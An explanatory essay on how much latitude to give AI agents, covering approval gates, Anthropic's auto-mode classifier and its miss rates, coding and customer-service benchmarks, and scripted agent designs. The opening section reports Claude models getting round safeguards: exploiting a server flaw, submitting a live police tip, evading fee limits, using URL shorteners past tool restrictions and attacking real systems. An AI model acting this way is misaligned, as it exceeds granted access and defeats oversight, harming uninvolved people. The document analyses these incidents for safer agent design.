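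The PocketOS agent used a permission it should never have had, but agents have also bypassed restrictions in other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) lists four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

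In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's form to send a tip about a homicide. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank. A tip can't be taken back once it is sent, and the work of following it up would have fallen to detectives who had no part in the test.

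A clearer instruction could plausibly have prevented the form submission. "Fill in forms but never submit them on live sites" is an easy rule for an agent to follow, though blocking submissions would be safer. The URL shorteners are a different problem, because Claude ran into an existing restriction and found a way around it. A limit in one tool is only partly enforced if the agent can reach the same place by another route, so the limit belongs at the network connection, which every route has to use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a limit of this kind.

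Anthropic had earlier been more confident in instructions. In July 2026 it disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Decoder reports that the company blamed a misconfigured test environment and thought a prompt stating which systems were off-limits might have prevented all of them. Anthropic's reassessment in September also found "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task. A clear prompt would probably have helped, but it is less effective when a model dismisses evidence that the prompt applies.

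### Do people read what they approve?

An approval gate may give less protection against irreversible actions than it seems to if users approve nearly every request. Claude Code originally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

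Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic tested this more directly by changing the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so people at work may be more careful. Even so, human approval is a poor last defense if its catch rate is anywhere near this low.

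At that rate, such a gate saves little in the invented example. If nobody catches the $500 error that costs $10 to undo, the agent costs $20.80 a case without a gate. If an employee spends $2 of her time approving each case and catches 13.6% of the errors, the cost falls to $20.13. If she catches 90%, it falls to $5.16.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has another model screen the agent's actions. Reading files and editing them within the project need no screening. For most other actions, a classifier checks the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions that seem dangerous and that the user hasn't authorized. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for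 new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on August 14, 2026.

Anthropic's published error rates vary with the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
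| Synthetic attacks made with the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |

The 17% miss rate matters most for everyday use because it comes from real cases in which Claude went too far. It is based on about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. A quick first check, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the same actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second, slower check reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic chose that balance for general programming, but a team working on a payment system might reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

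In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. So a vague instruction makes both the agent and the classifier less reliable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

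The classifier still did much better than the testers on the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that they approved, and they refused only six that it allowed. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, so an inattentive person added almost nothing. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

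Users were already starting a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Cursor's engineers Gomes and McPeak give a similar reason for automatic screening in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, writing that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Their classifier is more lenient when the stakes are low. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

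Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They are more likely to review carefully if the approval question requires some thought. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of requests to run an action but 39% of the plans it showed them for approval. For the kettle shop, this suggests approving small refunds automatically, up to a daily limit, and showing an employee what they need to judge the few large ones: the customer's photograph, the price, the delivery date, and the rule the agent selected.

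## What does agentic coding show about giving agents latitude?

According to Anthropic, programmers were the first to build and use agents on a large scale. Their experience shows how giving agents latitude works under favorable conditions, because software suits agents better than most kinds of work.

Suppose the kettle shop's website charges some customers twice for shipping. A programmer can write a test that places a sample order and fails if the shipping fee appears more than once. The test defines part of the desired outcome in a form a computer can check in seconds. The project's existing tests cover other parts, such as whether the sales tax is still right. If an agent damages the code, the programmer can discard its changes, because version control keeps every earlier version. But version control protects only the code. It wouldn't have restored PocketOS's database, and it can't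 return money that faulty code has already taken from customers.

Nobody knows at the start which files to change. The double charge could come from the shopping cart, the tax calculation or the link to the courier's price list. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agentless* that a project can have hundreds of files with thousands of lines each, while the repair may need only a few lines.

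In 2024, a fixed pipeline repaired more bugs than any open-source agent that Xia and colleagues compared it with, even though bug repair seems to call for an agent.

### A fixed search for an unknown fault

The pipeline, also called Agentless, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and took the same steps for every bug report:

1. The model reads the report and a list of the project's folders and files, then names the files most likely to need changes. A text search suggests others, and the code keeps the top three.
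2. The model sees an outline of those files, picks the relevant functions, reads them in full and marks the places to edit.
3. The model writes 40 candidate repairs.
4. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The code runs one of these and the project's existing tests on the candidates, drops those that do worst, and submits the repair that appears most often among the rest.

Xia and colleagues wrote down a good procedure for finding the fault, so the model never chooses the next step, even though the fault's location is unknown at the start. Much of what was unknown in program repair was that location, although the steps themselves had seemed unknown.

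The paper tested the pipeline on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source Python projects, and compared its results with those published for 26 agents. The table shows some of these results. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

| Tool | Model | Problems solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
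| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 | $4.28 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.04 |
| MentatBot (closed source) | GPT-4o | 38.0% | Not published | – |

Agentless was cheaper than most of the agents, but Moatless cost a quarter as much per solution, though it solved fewer problems. Eight closed commercial tools solved more than Agentless, up to 43% of the problems, although one was built on an earlier version of Agentless. MentatBot's result suggests that a better design was already possible with the same model, but its makers hadn't released the code, so outsiders couldn't see what it did differently.

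Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on the models' limited abilities. An agent could take 30 or 40 rounds on one problem, misuse its tools and be misled by bad results, so one wrong step affected every later one. OpenAI chose Agentless to demonstrate the programming ability of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### Going back after a failure

The weakest part of Agentless was the last step. The model wrote a test that reproduced the problem in 213 of the 300 cases, but only 94 of those tests passed when run on the developers' own repair. If no candidate repair passed the new test, the pipeline relied on the existing tests and submitted a repair anyway.

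*PatchPilot* (2025), which describes a later repair tool, criticizes Agentless for being unable to revise its diagnosis or its repairs when they fail validation. A failed repair often provides useful information. If the shop's programmer corrects the shopping cart and the double charge remains, she learns that the fault is probably somewhere else. An agent can use that knowledge to revisit any earlier step, whereas a pipeline's developer has to program each return in advance.

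This freedom helps only if the model interprets the failure correctly, and models have improved a lot. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from the same collection, had reached 80.9%. The leading agents didn't need an elaborate design. Anthropic says that in 2025 many of the most sophisticated agents, including Claude Code, worked in a single conversational thread.

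Newer models in simple loops have clearly overtaken the 2024 pipeline, but the models and the problem sets both differ, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the loop. A fair comparison would run Agentless with a 2026 model.

The fixed sequence has remained useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes using a simplified version of Agentless so that a model could practice writing repairs without also planning its actions or operating tools.

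### Tests that reject correct work

Better agents also exposed flaws in the tests that measured them. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

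Each problem in SWE-bench combines a real bug report or feature request with tests from the change that resolved it. The model sees the report or request but not the tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests loaded a function named "get_annotation", which the report didn't mention, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the report didn't specify. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three even though the report described only one.

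About 82 of the 500 problems therefore had known flaws. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, barely above the best model's 80.9%. Some models could do better by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. It could also recite the original solution to another problem from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recalled solutions too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page in the research group's benchmark collection, now labels the set "Flawed".

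Faulty tests cause a different problem in development work, where the agent can usually see them. If a developer uses tests to decide when an agent has finished, the agent may rewrite correct code until it satisfies a mistaken test. By Lahiri's measures, a test is unsound if it rejects correct solutions and incomplete if it accepts wrong ones. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were often unsound. Another benchmark deals with incompleteness.

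### Changes that pass but shouldn't be merged

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues presented a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For the second version (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026), more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for their own projects.

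Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark in which an agent works alone on an issue in a copy of a project. The benchmark checks the agent's change against hidden tests and the maintainer's criteria for correctness, side effects, style and project conventions. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares eight models, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest on FrontierCode 2.0, at 47.3%. A change can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points elsewhere, so the score is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. The share without a blocking fault is probably somewhat higher.

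Suppose an agent fixes the double shipping charge in the shop's online checkout but leaves the same bug on the page employees use for telephone orders. The programmer's test passes because it covers only the online checkout. A thorough programmer would have looked for the same bug elsewhere. Cognition uses "thoroughness" for this kind of requirement, which nobody wrote down but the agent could have inferred from the request and the code. Maintainers also expect a change to reuse the project's existing functions and to include tests that would catch the bug if it returned.

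Carrying out detailed instructions is a different skill. Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark, can specify almost everything, and one of its tasks even states how much faster the new program must be. Cognition gives several models' scores on both benchmarks:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 47.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 61.5% | 43.8% |
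| Kimi K3.1 | 59.7% | 19.9% |
| SWE-2.1 | 50.0% | 41.3% |

Kimi K3.1 nearly matches GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench but scores less than half as high on FrontierCode. A developer who chose it for its Terminal-Bench score might be disappointed by how it handles a two-sentence request. SWE-2.1 shows the opposite pattern, but Cognition built both that model and FrontierCode, so its good FrontierCode score is weaker evidence.

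The maintainers' standard is also stricter than ordinary practice, so human programmers would probably lose points on this benchmark too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. In its reviews, Cognition often found unusual cases that the original programmers had missed, and in one project an agent found a security hole in the merged code.

A developer can write some of these expectations into an agent's instructions and have software check a few of them. Others become apparent only when someone who knows the project reads the change.

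### From approving to interrupting

As programmers gain experience with an agent, they supervise it differently. Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different numbers of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

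Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while people who let Claude run step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how closely anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. They also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

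Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% to ask for missing passwords or access. The large share of stops that offered choices fits Ji and colleagues' suggestion that agents ask more readily when they can list the options. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments, and the count can't include questions it should have asked but didn't.

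Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% were to change the requirements. Much of what users contributed was therefore information the agent lacked, which a better instruction could sometimes have supplied at the start.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was gradual across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. It concludes that models can handle more freedom than people give them. As evidence, it reports that between August and December 2025 Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions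 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models would produce the same pattern, because people intervene less when there is less to correct.

All of these figures end in early 2026. Auto mode has since become the default on many plans, so a user who now leaves Claude to run is often relying on a classifier that wasn't in the product when Anthropic collected the data.

### Where delegation pays

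Success varies greatly even among tasks that expert users choose to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from November, examines how the company's researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results for October. Agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Across all kinds of tasks, their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight.

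Monitoring a training run and writing code that serves a model differ in difficulty, so the gap between 79% and 25% doesn't measure the effect of latitude alone. A monitoring agent looks for signs of trouble in incoming measurements. Serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, and a small mistake can make the whole attempt useless.

Another AI system probably judged which attempts had succeeded, a method OpenAI describes in a September post. The post leaves out cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the post needed at least one human intervention.

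Delegating a task to an agent can save time even when the agent's success rate is low. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a success saves the researcher T hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c hours, then delegating saves time on average when p × T is greater than c. For a task that would take three hours by hand, p × T is about 2 hours 22 minutes at a 79% success rate and 45 minutes at 25%. Delegating is therefore worthwhile at both rates if instructing and checking take 20 minutes, but only at 79% if they take an hour.

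The calculation assumes that she notices every failure and that a failed attempt does no harm. It also leaves out the price of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. On the other hand, a failed attempt may be partly usable. Stripe, which processes online payments, finds that an imperfect result from one of its agents is often a good starting point for an engineer.

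### Stripe's minions

Stripe calls these agents minions. In Stripe's *Minions*, a pair of posts by the engineer Alistair Gray, it describes a hybrid design in which fixed code and agents take turns:

1. An employee mentions the minion in a Slack conversation about a problem. Before the model starts, code fetches the documents and tickets that the conversation links to.
2. An agent writes the change, choosing its own steps.
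3. Code runs linters, programs that detect style errors and common mistakes, and then uploads the change.
4. Code runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million, and applies a ready-made fix to any failure that has one.
5. If tests still fail, an agent gets one chance to repair the change. Code uploads it and runs the tests again.
6. The change goes back to the employee, whether or not the tests passed. If it looks good, the employee asks another engineer to review it.

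The agent steps have wide latitude because nobody can predict what a change will require. Running the linters involves no decision, so they run every time. Stripe says that putting such predictable steps in code saves money and gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. The limit of two test rounds is also meant to save time and computing, since further attempts bring smaller gains.

Minions never ask for permission to act. Each one runs on its own temporary machine, with no access to customer data, live services or the open internet, so its mistakes affect only that machine. It can also use only a small selection of Stripe's nearly 500 internal tools. These limits give much stronger protection than PocketOS's staging environment did. Stripe had built the temporary machines for its human engineers years earlier. A company without anything similar would have to include building them in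 the cost of giving agents this much freedom.

Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week that were written entirely by minions, but it doesn't publish how many runs its engineers abandon or how much they have to correct. It also doesn't compare minions with an agent that controls the whole process, so its claim that the fixed steps improve reliability is an engineering judgment.

Unattended work is also a small part of Stripe's use of AI. Stripe says in its *Developer keynote* that its engineers created over 57,000 changes with AI assistants in March 2026. At 1,000 to 1,300 changes a week, minions would add about 4,400 to 5,800 a month, roughly a tenth as many. Stripe recommends minions for work such as fixing tests that fail at random or the small problems that pile up for the engineer on call. Its engineers can still plan and work alongside Claude Code or Cursor.

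The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz adopted Stripe's design for his own automated tasks after an agent that controlled everything was confident but not always accurate. *Is AI Doing Less & Less?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that plain code now runs 65% of the steps in his 14 workflows. Four workflows, including email routing, don't use a model at all. He left only two entirely to agents, one for converting data and one for investigating errors. Both are mostly programming, and he found that the model needed freedom to explore.

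## What does customer service show about scripts and agents?

A programmer can test a coding agent's change before anyone uses it, but a support agent deals with a live customer who describes the problem in her own words. No developer can list every way a conversation might begin. One kettle buyer writes "it's leaking everywhere", another sends a photograph with no text, and a third asks about the warranty before mentioning the crack. The shop's response is far more predictable, because a written policy sets who can get a refund, by when and up to what amount, and an employee or a program has to check that the person asking is the one who paid.

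Customer service mixes unpredictable conversation with fixed rules, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found that pipelines and agents performed almost equally well on retail service. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, first left both the conversation and the rules to a model, and later moved many of the rules into code.

### Agentforce before and after the script

Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes how Agentforce, the company's platform for building service and sales agents, originally worked. A model picked the topic that best matched the customer's message, chose an action from that topic's list, read the result, and repeated this until it could reply. A business could write instructions such as "always look up the account first", but it could not force one action to follow another. Salesforce says in its guide for software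 architects that even a simple exchange took at least three model calls, and that the same request could take a different route the next time.

The company's post says that agents follow such instructions 95% of the time, and that most companies find a 5% failure rate unacceptable for something like order returns. The 95% looks like a round number rather than a measurement. At a 5% failure rate, a shop with 30 refunds a week would mishandle about 78 a year.

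Agents also "drifted", losing track of their task when users asked distracting questions. Salesforce addressed both problems with Agent Script, a language that combines code with instructions to the model. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* reported on the language in October 2025, and Salesforce made it generally available in February 2026.

The architects' guide gives the example of a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has supplied both account numbers and a valid amount, then checks the transfer limit and the balance. The platform leaves the transfer tool off the model's tool list until every check passes, so nothing the customer says before then can make the model use it. The model asks for missing details and explains any refusal.

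A version for the kettle shop might look like this, in plain English rather than Agent Script's own syntax:

```
Before each model call, code does this:
    look up the order, if it isn't loaded yet
    set refund_open to true only if
        the customer has proved her identity,
        delivery was within the last 30 days,
        the price is at most $100, and
        the shop hasn't already refunded the item

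The model gets these instructions:
    Find out what is wrong with the item.
    If refund_open is false, explain why
    and offer to pass the case to an employee.

The model sees these tools:
    issue_refund        only while refund_open is true
    pass_to_employee    always
```

The conditions for a refund stay the same even if the customer complains about the courier or asks for a recipe halfway through the conversation. The check for an earlier refund is important because the platform keeps a tool available after the model has used it. Salesforce warns that a model may otherwise call the same tool repeatedly.

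It also advises developers never to let the model set the value that makes a tool available. This advice is easy to follow for a bank transfer, because software can check every condition. But the shop refunds only damaged goods, so someone or something has to judge from a message or photograph whether the kettle is damaged. The script guarantees that no refund goes out after 30 days, but it can't guarantee that the kettle was damaged.

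Even the coded parts don't always run. Agent Script lets a developer place checks after the model's reasoning, but the platform skips them if the model shows a tool's output directly to the customer, so the developer has to know which code the platform can skip.

### Did Salesforce lose confidence in language models?

Around the end of 2025, news reports presented the change as a retreat from language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* summarizes a report by The Information in which Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing at Salesforce, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backing away from language models.

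Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, gave Morgan a different explanation in an interview for *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said a language model had never been enough by itself, and that customers moving from trials to real work needed controls around it. In financial services or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay".

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Salesforce did stop relying on the model to keep multi-step processes in order, which is a retreat from the original design. But models still interpret requests and write replies, and Agent Script was already public when Parulekar's remark appeared. Salesforce sold the agents that skipped steps and now sells the tool that stops them from doing so, so its statements about how badly prompts work are also advertisements for Agent Script.

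Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* shows that adding rules can go too far. It describes a service agent that was so helpful it recommended competitors' software. The company told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company fixed this with a looser instruction, telling the agent to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce. A list of conditions could not easily have covered every such conversation, whereas a refund deadline is simple to write as a condition.

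### Getting it right every time

The best-known test of service agents comes from Sierra, another company that sells them. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a written policy, a set of tools and a database of orders or flights. A second model played the customer, following a script hidden from the agent. For example, a customer might ask to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the agent would have to refuse, and offer to cancel the ticket if she had booked it within the past 24 hours. A program then compared the final database with the one correct result and checked that the agent had told the customer any required facts.

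Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. The benchmark estimates this by running the agent on a task at least k times and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, an agent that succeeds in three runs out of four scores 75% for one attempt, 50% for two attempts (three of the six possible pairs contain only successes) and 0% for four attempts. The benchmark then averages the results over all tasks.

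Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while another has an 80% chance on every task. Both average 80%, so they would fail the same number of customers. But when all four attempts must succeed, the first still scores 80% and the second scores 41%. Only the first agent's developer can identify the requests that will fail and send them to employees, because the second agent could fail on any request.

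Real agents fall between these extremes. The retail, airline and telecom results below come from *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), and the banking results come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

| Type of service | Model | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| Telecom | GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 19.3% |
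| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The banking tasks are harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The average task draws on about 19 of them and takes nine or ten tool calls. When Sierra gave the agents the right documents at the start, the best score rose only to about 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules rather than finding them.

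Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The banking scores are more encouraging, because the newer GPT-5.5 was both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-5.2. Its score for four attempts was 55% of its score for one, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2.

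More recent models do better on a single attempt. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first at the start of December 2026, with 51.3%. On a Japanese version of the older tests, Claude Fable 5 solved 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, *J-tau*, 2026). The top score on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard for the English airline tasks, was only 80.0% in November 2026, from GPT-5.1. Scores from different publishers aren't directly comparable, because changing the model that plays the customer changes the results.

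The tests themselves have faults. Yano and colleagues judged about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks invalid. In some of them, the simulated customer didn't know which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess. The researchers also found that the scoring left out runs that kept ending in an empty reply. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks with those runs left out and 28.7% when they counted as failures.

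An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. In one airline task, the policy forbids the cancellation the customer wants, so the program checks only that the database hasn't changed. OpenRouter points out that an agent that turned away every customer would pass this task. GPT-4o mini correctly refused the cancellation in one run but made it in another, which is the kind of inconsistency pass^k is meant to expose.

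Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, its release of the banking and voice tests, reports that text agents with reasoning completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% on realistic phone calls with noise and interruptions. Calls often failed at the identity check, after the agent misheard a name or an email address. Putting the identity check into code stops the agent from skipping it but won't help it hear the name or address correctly.

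### The right result by the wrong procedure

Comparing databases doesn't show how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an agent could process a return without getting the confirmation the policy required and still pass. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such cases occur, using 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits.

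In one task, a customer reports a wrong transaction by telephone. If the bank requires written confirmation, US rules oblige it to tell her so and give her the address to send it to. An agent can file the dispute without error but not tell her this, and she may then never send the letter.

Across seven models, agents reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they did so while following every required step in only 13.8% of all runs. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. GLM-5.1 did both most often, in 21.7% of its runs.

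These numbers probably exaggerate the danger, because a run fails if it misses even one requirement, however minor. Another model judged most of the failures. A software expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with about 95% of the model's failure verdicts, but the researchers had used those same runs to improve the model's judging, so it may be less accurate on new ones. They also say that failing the benchmark doesn't prove a breach of the law. Still, a bank that checked only whether its disputes were correct would miss most of these omissions.

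Putting one step into code doesn't make the other steps more reliable. In the normal version of the test, software submits a request only after the customer has confirmed the details. Yu and colleagues compared this with a version in which GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself. Excluding the checks specific to submission, GPT-5.4 met all the requirements in 20.8% of runs when software controlled submission and 18.3% when the model did, a difference too small to mean much. If a bank must give customers a notice, the safest design is for code to send the notice too.

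In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) show when a fixed procedure makes a difference. They work at Observe.AI, a supplier of call-center software. Like Schabert and Peters, they gave models the same procedures either in one long prompt or one step at a time, with code choosing each step based on the previous result. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or reordered a single tool call.

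| GPT-4o's score | Whole procedure in the prompt | Code controls the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes normally | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The code helped only when a tool failed or information was missing. In those cases, the agent with the long prompt often carried on to steps that should have waited. A demonstration with cooperative customers would therefore show no advantage for the script. GPT-4o is old, and a newer model might recover better without help. Observe.AI says its clients use the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 calls a day, but doesn't give results for those calls.

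Kang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with a lighter form of control. They turned each written policy into a chart of required steps. Before each of the agent's replies, a second copy of the model identified the customer's place on the chart and gave the agent its next instruction. In telecom, the share of tasks the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. In retail it rose from 60% to 61%, which could easily be chance.

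The difference probably comes from the policies. Kang and colleagues count 54% of the telecom requirements as dependent on order, compared with under 4% in retail. A telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and then check whether it worked. Most retail rules are conditions, such as proof of identity before a refund, and the agent can meet them in any order. A kettle shop probably needs conditions on its refund tool more than a fixed sequence of questions.

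When the agent had the chart but not the second model, its score for four attempts on a smaller set of retail tasks fell from 58% to 35%. The full system cost about $0.40 a conversation in extra model calls. An agent that repeated a forbidden action immediately after a warning could still carry it out, so Kang and colleagues advise against relying on the system alone when the stakes are high.

### Resolved, correct or abandoned

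Companies that use service agents usually publish a deflection rate, the share of conversations that never reach an employee, or a resolution rate, whose definition varies by company. Salesforce's *Proving the Power of Script* reports that Datasite, which makes software for mergers and acquisitions, raised its deflection rate from the low 60s to an average of 82% after adopting Agent Script.

Part of this increase may have come from making employees harder to reach. The new script doesn't let the agent hand a conversation to an employee until the customer has asked a proper question. Some customers who used to type "human, please" will now get a good answer from the agent and others will close the window, but both outcomes raise the deflection rate.

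Better evidence comes from Grant Roberson, who built the Datasite agent and then read about 400 of its conversations. He found two without a clean answer, whereas the older design failed roughly a third of the time. He was checking his own work, and Salesforce published the result to promote its product. But reading the answers is the right way to check them, and lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in failures.

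Salesforce's other figures are harder to interpret. *Salesforce Flips the Support Script* (2026), a marketing analysis that cites the company's newsroom, reports that the agent on Salesforce's own help site had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, but doesn't define "resolved." It also reports customer satisfaction similar to that for human staff. Salesforce's *Winning the Agentic Era* says the publisher Wiley increased case resolution by 40%, which could mean a rise from 30% to 42% or from 60% to 84%.

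The reported resolution rate can depend heavily on how a company defines "resolved." Intercom, which charges for each conversation that its Fin agent resolves, has counted conversations as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Suppose a shop's agent has 1,000 conversations and passes 180 to employees. Of the other 820 customers, 700 get the right answer, 60 believe a wrong one, and 60 give up. The shop would report 82% deflection, and under a definition like Intercom's it could also report 82% resolution, though the agent answered only 70% of customers correctly.

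To separate these groups, the shop can have an employee check a random sample of conversations against the policy, as Roberson did, to find the wrong answers. It can also count the customers who contact it again about the same problem within a week, through any channel, which finds many of those who gave up. Satisfaction surveys don't reliably find either group, since a customer who has just received a wrong answer may be happy with it.

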